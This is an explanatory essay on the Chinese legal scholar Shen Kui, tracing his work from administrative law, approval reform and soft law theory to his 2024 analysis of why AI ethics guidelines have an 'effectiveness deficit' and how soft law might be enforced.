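# Shen Kui: from administrative law to data and AI governance

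## Who is Shen Kui, and what posts has Shen held?

Shen Kui (沈岿) is a professor at Peking University Law School in Beijing who specializes in administrative law, the law that governs what government agencies may do, how they must do it, and what redress people have against them. Shen entered the university as a law student in 1988, earned three degrees there, and has taught there since 1998. Shen's earlier books and articles cover state compensation, food safety, and the balance between state power and citizens' rights. The later writing covers ethics rules for artificial intelligence and China's national system of online identification.

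Administrative lawyers approach AI through government agencies, which write and enforce many of the detailed rules for a new technology and also use it on the people they govern. Shen discussed related issues in an autumn 2018 lecture to new doctoral students, which Peking University Law School published in summary. Shen described online trade, social life and games that crossed national borders and were hard to regulate, and said that e-commerce platforms in particular had taken on many tasks that nobody used to expect of a private party. When listeners asked afterwards whether private law or administrative law should govern the platforms, Shen suggested working out "general principles of law" that would apply across the branches of law.

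### Four legal terms

Administrative law governs, for example, how a government takes homes for redevelopment. Under China's expropriation rules, if most of the affected owners in an old district believe that the compensation plan breaks the regulation, the city or county government must hold a hearing with owners and members of the public and revise the plan accordingly. Shen used this example in the lecture that Peking University Law School recorded, and explained that the first public draft would have allowed the redevelopment of dilapidated housing only if 90 per cent of the owners consented. The drafters dropped that threshold because it did not suit every case. Chinese textbooks traditionally divide administrative law into basic principles, the organisation of agencies, the acts that agencies perform, and supervision and remedies. The hearing requirement belongs to the third part, and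 a lawsuit over the compensation would belong to the fourth.

Hard law means rules that the state can enforce with sanctions, such as those on customs duty. In another lecture in the Peking University Law School series, the criminal lawyer Chen Xingliang discussed a Chinese citizen who flies in from Hong Kong with ten kilograms of gold and pays no duty on it. Chen concluded that this is smuggling under Article 153 of the Criminal Law, even though the article that names gold covers only taking it out of the country. The traveller faces prosecution even if they disagree with the rule.

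Soft law consists of rules of conduct, such as guidelines, codes and industry pledges, that work without state coercion. Examples include the rules a Chinese shopping platform writes for its sellers and a university's rules on plagiarism. Speakers discussed both at a soft law conference in Beijing in December 2018, according to *季度简报* (2018), a quarterly bulletin of the Peking University Center for Constitutional and Administrative Law. One speaker, the evidence scholar He Jiahong, remarked that hard law is not hard and soft law is not really soft either. There is some truth in this. Hard and soft law differ in who backs the rule, and only loosely in how much a breach hurts, so a seller who loses a shop on a large platform may suffer more than a driver who pays a fine.

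Risk regulation is government action against harms that are uncertain and have not yet happened. Genetically modified food is the standard example, because the regulator has to decide whether to allow it, and on what terms, even if nobody has fallen ill. According to Peking University Law School's summary of the 2018 lecture, Shen followed the usual division of the work into assessing the risk, managing it and communicating with the public about it. Communication is hard because people judge danger by what is vivid, recent or familiar. They tend to believe that natural chemicals do less harm than artificial ones and that prescription drugs are always safe, and they may blame a village's pesticide for a baby's birth defects. Shen argued that nobody can design a workable system of risk regulation without understanding these habits.

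### Degrees and visits abroad

Shen entered university in September 1988 and received a bachelor's degree in 1992, a master's in 1995 and a "Juris Doctor" in 1998, according to *Professor Shen Kui, Constitutional and Administrative Law*, an undated English faculty page from Peking University Law School. A profile of Shen in ChinaFile (2020), an online magazine about China, gives the same years for the three degrees but lists the last as a Ph.D.

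In the United States, a Juris Doctor is a three-year professional degree for future lawyers, while a Ph.D. is a research degree with a dissertation. *宪法与行政法方向*, a 2016 programme for students from Peking University's Center for Constitutional and Administrative Law, lists Shen's degree as a 法学博士, literally a doctorate in law, which is the ordinary Chinese research doctorate in the field. *Professor Wang Xixin, Constitutional Law and Administrative Law* (2014), a colleague's faculty page at Peking University Law School, uses "Doctor of Laws" for the doctorate Wang received there a year after Shen. "Juris Doctor" on Shen's page looks like a mistranslation, and "Ph.D." describes the degree better for foreign readers.

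Shen began teaching at the university straight after the doctorate and rose to associate professor and then professor, with the right to supervise doctoral students. Peking University Law School's page doesn't date these promotions. It lists Shen's research fields as administrative law, the constitution, state compensation, human rights and risk governance.

ChinaFile lists Shen as a visiting scholar at Columbia Law School in 1998 and at Georgetown Law Center in 2002, and as a Fulbright visiting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania's law school in 2017 and 2018. After the Pennsylvania visit, Shen was one of five commentators at a lecture in Beijing on 25 December 2018, according to Peking University Center for Constitutional and Administrative Law. Neysun Mahboubi, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of contemporary China, gave the lecture, which was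 about the Trump administration and the rule of law.

### Offices and advisory work

The table lists Shen's posts outside the ordinary teaching career. Most entries come from the ChinaFile profile, which the magazine last updated on 20 July 2020, more than six years ago. "Current" means current on that date.

| Post | Known dates | Standing in July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vice dean, Peking University Law School | 2006–2014 | Ended |
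| Adjunct professor, East China University of Political Science and Law | 2014–2017 | Ended |
| Director, Research Centre for Human Rights and Humanitarian Law, Peking University | None | Probably ended |
| Vice chairman, academic board of the law school | None | Probably ended |
| President, Soft Law Society of the China Behavior Law Association | In office in December 2018 | Probably ended |
| Executive chairman, Committee on Government Regulation, China Administrative Law Society | None | Probably ended |
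| Executive director, Center for Constitutional and Administrative Law, Peking University | From October 2018 | Unclear |
| Member, legal counsel committee of the national drug regulator | None | Current |
| Member, legal counsel committee of Beijing's Xicheng District government | None | Current |

"Probably ended" is an inference from ChinaFile's wording. ChinaFile uses the past tense for the human rights centre, the academic board and the two learned societies, and the present tense for the two advisory seats. It also mentions the two societies in the same sentence as the vice deanship and the adjunct post, which had certainly ended. But a hasty editor could have written the same sentences while Shen still held some of the posts. Shen's presidency of the soft law society has at least one firm date, 15 December 2018, when Shen gave a keynote report as president to nearly 70 scholars and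 practitioners at its annual meeting.

Shen's advisory seats matter for reading Shen's work because both were with kinds of agency that administrative law exists to restrain. A drug regulator deals with risk every day, because it must approve or refuse medicines before anyone can know all their effects. Xicheng is a central district of Beijing, and a district government is the level of the state that many residents deal with directly. Advising such agencies gives a scholar knowledge that is hard to get from books, but also some reason to soften criticism of them. The public record of the two committees doesn't show what advice Shen gave.

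On 18 October 2018 Jiang Ming'an, who had led the Peking University Center for Constitutional and Administrative Law since its foundation, stepped down as director. According to the university's own bulletin, Wang Xixin took over, made Jiang honorary director and appointed Shen executive director (执行主任). The bulletin does not describe the executive director's duties, and the ChinaFile profile does not mention the post.

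It is uncertain how long the appointment lasted. The 2020 edition of Peking University Center for Constitutional and Administrative Law's *宪法与行政法方向* lists Wang as director, their colleague Zhan Zhongle as deputy director, and Shen only as a full-time researcher. Shen's entry repeats the one from 2015 word for word, so it is more likely that nobody had updated it than that the post had lapsed.

Much of Shen's career has been at the Center, a substantial institution in Chinese public law. It was founded in December 1999 as the Public Law Research Center and took its present name in October 2002. It grew out of a constitutional law teaching group from the early 1950s, which later added administrative law and gained the right to award master's degrees in 1981 and doctorates in 1985. The Center is one of the Ministry of Education's key research bases. According to Peking University Center for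 Constitutional and Administrative Law, its researchers helped draft more than twenty national laws, including those on administrative litigation, state compensation and administrative licensing, and advised on more than fifty other laws and regulations. The account does not list contributions by person, so it does not show what Shen drafted.

The Center has four smaller centers under it, for people's congresses and parliaments, public participation, education law and soft law. Luo Haocai, who brought the idea of soft law into Chinese debate and whose work Shen took further, was honorary director of the main Center until Jiang took over. The Peking University Center for Constitutional and Administrative Law had begun to work on digital subjects by the 2018 handover. Its records for that year list a study of privacy and data protection for the internet company Baidu, under Wang, and a December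 workshop on smart contracts, which are agreements that a computer program carries out by itself, but they don't name Shen in connection with either.

### Teaching

The fullest record of Shen's courses is a set of programmes for students of the Juris Master (法律硕士), a professional master's degree in law. The Peking University Center for Constitutional and Administrative Law had noticed that, without a specialism, these students graduated with broad but shallow knowledge, little sense of belonging and a disadvantage in the job market, so in 2005 it began offering them one on a trial basis. From spring 2015 it taught new courses, described in its *公法与公共治理方向*, the programme for a track in "public law and public governance".

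The track took about twenty students a year. Applicants needed good first-year marks, a pass in the national level-six English examination or an equivalent, and an analysis of about 3,000 characters on a problem or case in the field. Graduates went to party committees, ministries, people's congresses, courts, large state companies and well-known law firms. State bodies took the largest share, so Shen was teaching future officials at least as much as future advocates.

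In 2015, Shen was the sole teacher of one of the four core courses, "Government Regulation: Theory and Practice" (政府监管理论与实务). It began with what justifies regulation, then covered the structure of the regulatory system, the tools agencies use, their costs and benefits, and the procedures agencies must follow. One topic was how government regulation relates to regulation by an industry and self-regulation by companies, the question behind much of the later argument over AI ethics rules. Each term, the class applied the theory to a field such as e-commerce or food safety. The Peking University Center for Constitutional and Administrative Law describes a discussion-based course with reports and a final paper. Students first needed a grounding in administrative law, including the statutes on licensing, penalties and emergencies.

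Three of the four books on the reading list were Chinese translations of works by British and American authors: Anthony Ogus on the legal forms and economics of regulation, Stephen Breyer on regulation and its reform, and Christopher Hood on how governments regulate themselves. The fourth was a study of regulatory agencies by the Chinese scholar Ma Yingjuan.

Shen taught a second course, on case studies in public law and governance, with Wang Xixin and the constitutional lawyer Zhang Qianfan. Its cases covered pollution, traffic, food safety, energy, infectious disease and deadlocked public decisions. By 2020 the course on regulation had become "Principles of Administrative Law", taught with Yu Qi, and the case course had become "Comparative Administrative Law", taught with Wang and Zhan Zhongle. The course descriptions from the Peking University Center for Constitutional and Administrative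 Law barely changed, however. The description of "Comparative Administrative Law" still listed pollution, traffic and food safety and named no foreign country, so the new titles are poor evidence that Shen's teaching changed.

Shen's teaching for doctoral students was more theoretical. The 2018 lecture was part of a series that grew out of their course on the frontiers of legal research, and the school opened it to other universities and the public. Shen spoke for three hours, including questions, about how the whole system of administrative law might have to change. According to Peking University Law School, the lecture contrasted the view of a monitor, who asks whether an agency has kept within the law, with that of a manager, who asks whether it has done its job well.

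## What did Shen work on before AI?

For some twenty years before writing about AI, Shen worked mainly on how to give a government enough power to do its job without leaving citizens unprotected against it. The manager and the monitor in the 2018 lecture represent two older answers to that problem. In management theory (管理论), which is associated with the Soviet Union and with Germany and Japan before the Second World War, administrative law is the state's instrument for running society, and citizens are mainly people with duties. Control theory (控权论), the usual view in Britain and the United States, is that administrative law exists to restrain officials.

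### The balance theory

Luo Haocai proposed a different view, the balance theory (平衡论), which seeks to balance government power and citizens' rights because agencies need power to do their work and citizens need rights strong enough to counter it. Shen took up the theory in *The Balance Theory: A Cognition Pattern of Administrative Law* (1999), the earliest of his books that ChinaFile lists.

The balance doesn't have to hold at every moment. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University described a "structural" equality between power and rights in a November 2018 talk on government contracts, summarised by the Peking University Center for Constitutional and Administrative Law. The agency is in the stronger position while it manages people, and the citizen is in matters of procedure and when someone reviews the agency's actions. In the redevelopment hearing, for example, the government draws up the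 compensation plan, but the owners can force it to listen and revise.

Balance is hard to measure, and lawyers who believe in it can still disagree about a given case. But the theory has had some practical use. At the December 2018 soft law conference, which opened with a minute's silence for Luo, Yin Shouge of Shanxi University used it to defend settlements between agencies and citizens. In his keynote there, Shen described the circumstances in which Luo had come up with both the balance theory and the idea of soft law.

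Yang Haikun (2013) counted the balance theory as one of the two important Chinese theories supporting equal legal status for government and people, but Zheng Chunyan (2015) still called control theory the prevailing view. Zheng thought control theory fit poorly with China's constitution, which does more to make the state realise rights than to keep it out of people's lives. Zheng also wanted scholars to look beyond the courts to how agencies reach decisions, and Shen's work was moving in the same direction.

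Shen also wrote *State Compensation Law: Doctrines and Cases* (2011, second edition 2017), about the law that lets people claim money from the state for harm it has caused them.

### What makes an agency legitimate?

*公共行政组织建构的合法化进路* (2005) examined how public bodies become legitimate, a theme Shen returned to in *Transition of Public Law and Legitimacy* (2010). Shen used "legitimacy" to mean general acceptance, meaning that people recognise an agency because its design, staff and powers fit what they want and fear from government.

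In the traditional view, an agency is legitimate only if an elected legislature creates it by statute or expressly authorises it. Shen thought this too simple for China, where government organisation was disorderly in ways that more statutes would not fix. Shen argued that the traditional view relied on a single source of legitimacy and put too much faith in formal rules and in designing institutions from scratch. Shen described an alternative, the "open and reflective" model, in which legitimacy can come from several sources and experience carries more weight.

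The danger is that an agency no legislature approved could point to its good results and call itself legitimate. Shen kept the legislature's route to legitimacy alongside the new one, so his argument does not let officials invent their own powers. It still requires less of the legislature than many lawyers would like.

### Why abolished approvals grow back

Shen's most detailed study of government power from these years is *解困行政审批改革的新路径* (2014), on a "new path" for reforming administrative approvals, the permissions people need from an agency before doing things such as opening a restaurant. The article won a first prize at the second Capital Outstanding Legal Research Awards (首都法学优秀成果奖), according to the Peking University Center for Constitutional and Administrative Law.

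Between November 2002 and January 2014, China's central government cancelled or adjusted 2,735 approvals in ten batches. The changes came in three waves with gaps of about three years, during which new approvals appeared. One approval the government abolished in November 2013, for bodies that assess the safe shipping of chemicals, was only two years old. Shen compared the reform to cutting chives, which soon grow again. Departments met their targets by giving up approvals of little value to them and kept the valuable ones.

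During fieldwork in Inner Mongolia, Shen found that a restaurant needed one permit from the food and drug department and another from the health department. The local joke was that one department ran the kitchen and the other ran the dining room. Each department insisted its own permit was necessary, although their experts admitted that either department could have done both jobs.

Shen opposed only some approvals, though. Some places had cut the review of environmental impact reports from 60 days to 5, and Fujian province had exempted 42 kinds of project from environmental approval. He doubted that this was legal, because the statutes gave the approving agencies no discretion to waive the review.

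China already had a law that should have stopped the regrowth. The Administrative Licensing Law, in force since July 2004, limits which bodies can create a licence and requires drafters to hear the public's views first. Under the law, a licence may be unnecessary if individuals can decide for themselves, if competition or a trade association can regulate the activity, or if inspection afterwards would be enough. Licences are also supposed to be evaluated regularly. Shen thought these rules would have worked if anyone had enforced them, but the law mostly relied on the bodies that create licences to check their own compliance.

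Nobody else was in a good position to do it. People's congresses were weak compared with the executive, and the departments that wanted approvals strongly influenced the drafting of legislation. Trade associations often depended on the government that was supposed to transfer work to them. The courts could not hear a direct challenge to a regulation that created an approval. They could examine lower-level rules as part of another case, but few businesses would ask them to, for fear that winning one case would put them at a lasting disadvantage. Departments could also avoid the law altogether by relabelling a licence as a "non-licensing approval".

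Shen's remedy was to create reform commissions, one under the central government and one under each provincial and city government. They would be advisory, with members from government, universities and non-governmental organisations. Anyone could propose a specific reform online, and a proposal with enough signatures would have to go on the agenda. Each commission would publish its reports and submit them to its government, which would file them with the standing committee of its people's congress. Deputies could then use them to question government departments. Shen also wanted a formal procedure for local experiments, with a time limit and an evaluation, so that officials couldn't break the law in the name of reform.

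Shen drew here on "administrative constitutionalism", a term from English-language scholarship. In Shen's version, a constitution has to shape how the executive works internally, as well as the courts and legislature around it. Outside pressure alone would not work in China because the outside bodies were too weak, and departments would not reform themselves without it. The commissions were meant to connect outside pressure with reform inside the departments.

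I think Shen's account of the problem is stronger than the proposed solution. Shen did not say who would choose the commissioners, which matters a great deal for bodies that sit under the governments they criticise. Their reports would also go to people's congresses, which the same article describes as too weak to supervise the executive. Publicity might make up for some of this, but the plan would depend mostly on it.

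Eight years after Shen's article, Lu Chao (2022), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, found that the licensing law still did little to constrain approval reform. Lu's proposals included a specialised agency and an explicit clause for authorising experiments, both close to what Shen had asked for.

Shen's English article "Administrative 'Self-Regulation' and the Rule of Administrative Law in China" (2018) belongs to the same line of research. Its title nearly matches that of a Chinese paper Shen published in 2011, so the article is probably a translation or reworking of that paper.

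### The Wuhan essay

Shen applied this kind of analysis to the COVID-19 outbreak in *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes*, published in The Regulatory Review on 20 April 2020, about three months after the city's lockdown. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, had said on national television that a local government could release information about the outbreak only with authorisation. Shen wrote that the mayor appeared to be shirking responsibility, but found that the law partly supported his claim.

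Two statutes differed on who should issue public health warnings. The infectious disease law left early warnings to the national and provincial health commissions. The Emergency Response Law of 2007 required local governments at the county level and above to issue a warning when a public health event was imminent. Contradictory announcements from China's more than 2,800 counties could cause chaos, but a warning that has to wait for the capital may come too late.

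China also had an online system, set up around 2003, through which hospitals could report directly to the national disease control centre. In 2013 the head of the national health authority told the legislature that the system had cut the average reporting time from five days to four hours. The system failed in Wuhan, even though the number of unexplained pneumonia cases had passed the threshold for a report. Hospital heads had to approve each report, and they answered to the city's health commission, which answered to the city government. The infectious disease law did not mention the system, so no statute expressly allowed doctors to bypass their superiors.

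According to The Regulatory Review, national experts set out for Wuhan only after someone leaked two of the city's 30 December emergency notices online. The first two teams found no human-to-human transmission. A member of the second team later said the team had repeatedly asked whether medical staff were infected and had received false answers. The announcement that the virus was spreading between people came on 20 January, twenty days after the first team arrived.

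Shen wanted a law to specify which warnings local governments must issue and which are the health commissions' responsibility, and to hold local leaders accountable for deciding to stay silent. Shen also wanted the law to stop treating an outbreak as a local matter once national authorities had stepped in. Shen mentioned protecting whistleblowers but said the essay was too short to discuss it.

The legal part of the essay is the most secure because it rests on the text of the statutes. The account of what officials were thinking is more speculative. Shen suggested that they feared a panic before the Chinese New Year and during the local political meetings, but acknowledged that no convincing official investigation had taken place and that the story came from fragments in the press and on social media.

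### From food safety to soft law

Warning people without frightening them is a problem of risk communication, which Shen had already studied in connection with food. Shen wrote a 2015 article on building risk communication through soft law and the book *Food Safety, Risk Governance and Administrative Law* (2018). Wang Ruixue, a legal scholar at Nankai University, cites the article in *公共治理视野下的软法工具* (2020), a study of soft law tools, for the way food regulators in several countries publish illustrated examples to help people understand a complicated risk and then make up their own minds.

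International lawyers had long used the term "soft law". According to Wang, Chinese scholars began to study it as a counterpart to hard law in domestic governance because Luo Haocai urged them to. In articles in 2005 and 2006, Luo and Song Gongde argued that government now shared public work with companies, associations and individuals, and that a mixture of hard and soft law should be China's basic way of dealing with public problems.

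Their 2009 book, *软法亦法* ("Soft Law Is Also Law"), went further and rejected the textbook definition of law as rules backed by state force. Luo and Song argued that people may obey a rule because they are following the crowd, agree with it, want a reward, or fear public opinion, their own organisation or the state. Only fear of the state requires state coercion, so they proposed a wider definition that could include soft law. HeinOnline published the English version, *Soft Law Governance*, and describes half of the book as devoted to this redefinition.

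If the definition is widened until every rule that people follow counts as law, the word stops being useful, and a powerful organisation can present its demands as law without going through any legal procedure. Luo recognised at least the second risk. He warned, in a passage that Wang quotes, that soft law can be bad law, just as hard law can, and insisted that it remain subject to the constitution.

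Luo and Song's list explains why people obey, but Shen was more interested in why they should. In a 2014 article, Shen defended the concept of soft law with a theory of law as communication, in which continued discussion and reasoned persuasion can get people to follow a rule without the threat of severe punishment. Shen gave a fuller answer in *论软法的有效性与说服力* (2022), on the validity and persuasive force of soft law, and summarised it in *论软法的实施机制* (2024).

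In Shen's view, a soft rule is valid if it does not conflict with hard law or the principles behind it, and if it roughly matches what the people concerned understand and expect as a better "public good". A valid rule ought to be followed, and how strongly it binds depends on who made it, how widely people accept its aim and how much discussion went into it.

Suppose a bakers' association asks its members to label allergens more clearly than the law requires. The request breaks no law, and most bakers and customers would probably consider it an improvement, so bakers ought to comply. The request would carry more weight if the association were well respected and had consulted its members first. Shen distinguishes the request's validity, meaning whether bakers should follow it, from its effectiveness, meaning whether they actually do.

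The condition about the public good is the harder one to apply. It works well for allergens, where hardly anyone objects to the aim. It gives much less guidance when a community is divided over what would be better, and whoever writes the rule will then be tempted to claim that the public agrees.

Shen later also narrowed the concept of soft law. The mainstream theory counted all rules that organisations make for themselves as soft law, because they come from self-government and not from the state. In *自治、国家强制与软法* (2023), Shen objected that many such rules are valid only because a higher legal rule authorises them, and that the state will ultimately enforce them. Some rules are therefore neither soft law nor hard law. A university's rules on plagiarism, a stock example of soft law, may well be among them if a statute gives the university the power to punish students.

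## What does Shen argue about ethics rules for AI?

In *论软法的实施机制*, a 2024 article on how soft law takes effect, Shen took up the problem that people may ignore a soft rule even when they have good reason to follow it. He used AI ethics norms as the test case, treating the published principles and guidelines for developing and using AI as soft law. The article is his fullest known statement on AI, and no sequel from 2025 or 2026 is known.

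The gap between validity and effectiveness is a problem for the theory because the usual definition of soft law assumes some practical effect. A rule that nobody follows and no state enforces hardly qualifies, yet most soft rules start out that way. Compliance also tends to be burdensome, and a company that complies early may lose ground to one that doesn't.

Shen went back to Luo and Song's six reasons for obeying a rule and found that three of them do little to get people to obey a new soft-law rule. People can't follow the example of others until many others comply. Fear of the state is a reason to obey hard law, not soft law. Agreement with the rule is a real but weak motive, because someone who willingly obeys hard law at least avoids a penalty, while someone who voluntarily follows soft law may only end up with higher costs. That leaves rewards, public opinion and pressure from one's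 own organisation, and Shen suspected that the practice of AI had produced other mechanisms as well.

### The effectiveness deficit

Shen's evidence comes from other researchers, mostly from 2018 to 2020. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents containing AI ethics norms and found eleven principles in them, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half, but the documents defined them differently and differed on how to put them into practice. Jobin and colleagues left open whether the documents influenced anyone's decisions.

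AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group in Berlin and Zurich, was more pessimistic. Only 10 of the more than 160 guidelines in its 2020 inventory had a mechanism for implementing them. Even the guidelines of the IEEE, the world's largest professional association of engineers, had little effect. Facebook, Google and Twitter didn't apply them, although many of their engineers belonged to the IEEE.

Researchers at North Carolina State University ran an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant answered eleven multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions in short scenarios. The researchers told one group to use the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and did not show the code to the other group. The two groups' answers did not differ to a statistically significant degree, among either students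 or professionals.

Shen calls this an "effectiveness deficit" (实效赤字), by analogy with a budget deficit, because a lot of effort goes into producing the norms but they have little effect.

None of these studies directly measured whether AI companies follow AI ethics norms, though. Jobin and colleagues compared the documents' contents. AlgorithmWatch's main figure counts guidelines that have some enforcement mechanism, but a company could follow a guideline without one. The experiment used eleven questions to test the effect of a general computing code, and answering them is very different from working on a product team with a deadline. Shen concludes from the experiment that ethics norms have no substantial influence on software development, which is a broader claim than it can support.

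Estimates of how many AI ethics rules have enforcement mechanisms also vary by survey. Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (2024), in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, cite an Arizona State University survey of 634 AI soft law programmes, 60 per cent of which listed no enforcement or implementation mechanism. That would leave about 40 per cent with one, compared with about 6 per cent in AlgorithmWatch's inventory. The two surveys presumably defined "mechanism" differently. The shortage of mechanisms is probably real, but there is no good estimate of its size.

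Shen rejects the stronger claim that the norms have almost no effect, for which the article cites the German ethicist Thilo Hagendorff. His first piece of evidence is that Google has reported every year on how it applies the AI principles it published in 2018. He admits that no neutral body has checked these reports. He also accepts that Google gave up its Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage because its employees protested, and not because of its principles. (The article dates the announcement to 2019, but the news report it cites is from June 2018. The contract was due to end in 2019.)

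Companies can repeal soft law they write themselves, and Google has since done so, which makes it a weaker example. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, which Shen had quoted in a footnote.

Shen's other evidence is mixed. Engineers have made progress on privacy, fairness and explaining how systems reach their results, though it is hard to know how much of this the norms caused. The number of guidelines has grown since 2016, which Shen calls a "promotion effect" (推介实效) and distinguishes from implementation. He notes that corporate social responsibility took decades to partly lose its reputation as whitewash. His best evidence comes from what he calls "micro-ethics", where researchers have turned broad principles into tools that people use at work.

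### Seven causes

Some of Shen's seven causes are predictable. Nobody enforces the norms. Most of them are vague, hardly more specific than the term "artificial intelligence", which covers a huge range of techniques. There are so many overlapping documents that even willing companies struggle to know which to follow. Compliance also takes time and money in an industry where speed matters, so careless companies may drive out careful ones.

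Shen also describes a compliance paradox. Engineers may need large amounts of data to build systems that protect privacy, but collecting that data may have involved invading people's privacy. He acknowledges that there isn't enough research to say how common this is.

Shen takes another cause from sociology, by way of Hagendorff. Ulrich Beck compared ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft. Niklas Luhmann saw modern society as a set of systems, each running on its own logic, which outsiders can influence only slightly. On Luhmann's view, ethicists have little influence over business or science.

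The seventh cause is fatalism. Most guidelines describe AI as a force that will transform the world whatever anyone does, so people can only adapt and deal with the consequences. Shen's examples include the Montreal Declaration of 2018 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

Shen calls the lack of enforcement the generally recognised root cause, but later calls fatalism the root cause too. The difference matters because other kinds of pressure can make up for weak enforcement, but a certificate for ethical software won't change much if governments and companies have already decided that AI development comes first.

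### Why keep soft law?

Shen gives five reasons to keep soft law, most of them based on the weaknesses of hard law. The best known of these weaknesses is the "pacing problem". Technology changes faster than legislatures can respond, while soft law is quicker to write and revise. Soft law can also suit particular technologies, and it lets companies, engineers and lawyers experiment together. The IEEE's ethics initiative, for instance, identified 120 issues and offered recommendations that companies could choose from. A widely accepted norm creates some pressure to comply even without sanctions. Finally, soft law can cross borders. The EU's AI Act influences lawmakers elsewhere, but it doesn't directly bind a small foreign company that stays out of the European market.

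The argument from variety is a good one. When critics complained that facial recognition worked badly on darker skin, Microsoft publicized its efforts to make it more accurate. Other critics replied that better recognition could make things worse for Black communities, which have long been targets of surveillance. A law that only required equal accuracy would not address their objection.

The argument from speed fits the EU better than China. Jiang Xiaojuan (2025) notes in *分布式AI治理* ("Distributed AI Governance") that the EU's AI Act took three years and four months from proposal to entry into force. China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT.

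Chinese agencies can, and often do, issue binding rules without waiting for the legislature. Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview, start with the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which require services to let users switch off personalised recommendations and forbid them from using people's habits to charge unreasonably different prices. Rules on synthetic content followed in January 2023. Soft law may still be faster than binding rules in China, but only slightly.

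### One rule, six mechanisms

Shen's main contribution is a classification of indirect ways to get soft law followed. One example of soft law is the rule that developers should document the data they train a model on. Without that documentation, a hospital that wants to buy software for reading chest X-rays can't tell whether the training images included any children.

Developers first need a technical method. One of Shen's two examples is "Datasheets for Datasets", in which Timnit Gebru's research team proposes a standard form for recording why a dataset was created, what it contains and how it was collected and processed. The team published the paper in March 2018 and had revised it into an eighth version by December 2021. Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying the form internally. Shen's other example is ECCOLA, a Finnish method for working ethical questions into the short cycles in which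 programmers develop software.

A general form then needs adapting to the job, a step Shen calls the benchmark mechanism. He takes the idea from a Japanese study of care robots, which found that a robot that helps people bathe raises different concerns from one that helps them walk. For the X-ray software, the datasheet might cover patients' ages, the make of the scanner and who labelled the images.

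Organisations have to maintain the form and persuade others to use it. Shen puts more trust in independent watchdogs and research teams than in governments, which may go easy on a growing industry, or companies, which may only want good publicity. Gebru's own career is an example, since Google, according to Shen, fired her in 2020 over a paper that criticised large language models.

Pressure can come from the press, employees or other stakeholders, and monitoring bodies. Journalists could name the X-ray companies that publish no datasheets, and engineers could protest. In one of Shen's examples, Google dissolved an ethics board in 2019, little more than a week after setting it up, because thousands of employees objected to its members. In another, 11,500 American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI through a 148-day strike in 2023. Monitoring has been less successful. In 2015 the legal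 scholar Gary Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed a committee to coordinate AI governance and give early warning of problems, but nobody set it up.

Incentives instead reward companies that comply. A neutral body could certify the datasheet, a journal could require one before publishing a paper on the software, and a regulator could inspect well-documented companies less often. Shen considers purchasing the most direct incentive, especially when the government is the buyer. If public hospitals bought only documented software, developers would have a commercial reason to fill in the datasheet.

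The last mechanism is interaction with hard law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken ethical promise as an unfair or deceptive practice, so an X-ray developer that advertised datasheets and never produced them would be taking a legal risk. Legislators can also turn a soft rule into a hard one. As an example, Shen says that California wrote the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, into state legislation. This is misleading, because the California legislature only passed a resolution in 2018 that supported the principles. It imposed no duties on AI developers, which makes it closer to soft law.

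In the X-ray case, buyers and regulators would probably have the most influence. Public pressure would have less, because patients never see the datasheet. The mechanisms also don't address some of Shen's seven causes. A datasheet can record that a hospital handed over images without asking patients, but it can't undo that, and no form will make a government less fatalistic.

### Does it work in China?

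Nearly all of Shen's examples of implementation are American, European or Japanese. In the article, Shen mentions several Chinese documents, including the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 and the national ethical norms of September 2021, but does not examine whether anyone follows them.

This matters most for public pressure, which Shen says needs an open environment for public opinion, consumers who care about ethics, and a market where they can choose a compliant company. Employee protests depend on the wider institutional and cultural setting, and watchdogs must be allowed to exist. Shen doesn't discuss how far China meets these conditions.

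Jiang gives a Chinese case in which pressure did work. In early 2025, a new user agreement for Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant, gave the company a permanent, irrevocable and free licence to whatever users uploaded and whatever the assistant produced for them. Users objected, and some called for a boycott. Tencent revised the agreement three times between 1 and 5 March, apologised, and promised that by default it would not use the content to improve its models. Jiang writes that the government said nothing throughout.

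The users could read the offending clause, had their own material at stake, and could very easily switch to a rival. Few of these advantages would apply to the X-ray datasheet. Jiang recognises part of the difficulty, which is that only developers really know how their algorithms run, and therefore wants the state to make disclosure compulsory. Jiang also wants the state to deal with the most serious harms. Compulsory disclosure would fix a weakness in Shen's scheme, because the public can't put pressure on companies over things it doesn't know about.

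Zeng and colleagues looked more closely at Chinese soft law and found little sign that it works. Megvii, Tencent and Alibaba had set up ethics committees, but Zeng and colleagues found no published review cases or transparency reports. One internet industry association had issued dozens of pledges, but few companies had told it that the pledges were useful. Soft law can also be unlawful. In July 2023, sixteen carmakers promised not to disrupt the market with "abnormal" prices, and their association had to withdraw the clause because it conflicted with competition law.

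Zeng and colleagues want hard law to support soft law. They would have regulators keep a register of soft rules and review them, put ethics review into law, and turn mature soft rules into hard ones. Their position is close to Shen's. They cite his earlier article on data governance for the point that soft law works poorly without hard law as a foundation, and they share his interest in certification and rewards. The main difference is the register, which would cover pledges like the carmakers'. It would also slow soft law down and give officials more control over it, whereas two of Shen's main reasons for wanting soft law are its speed and variety.

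### Rules and legislation in 2026

China has since made part of AI ethics compulsory. In April 2026, ten government departments issued trial measures on ethics review. The review must consider human well-being, fairness and controllability, and covers the criteria for selecting training data, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains in its introduction to the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, that companies, universities and other organisations that develop AI must set up an ethics committee or use an outside one. It adds that the review must confirm that the technology does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

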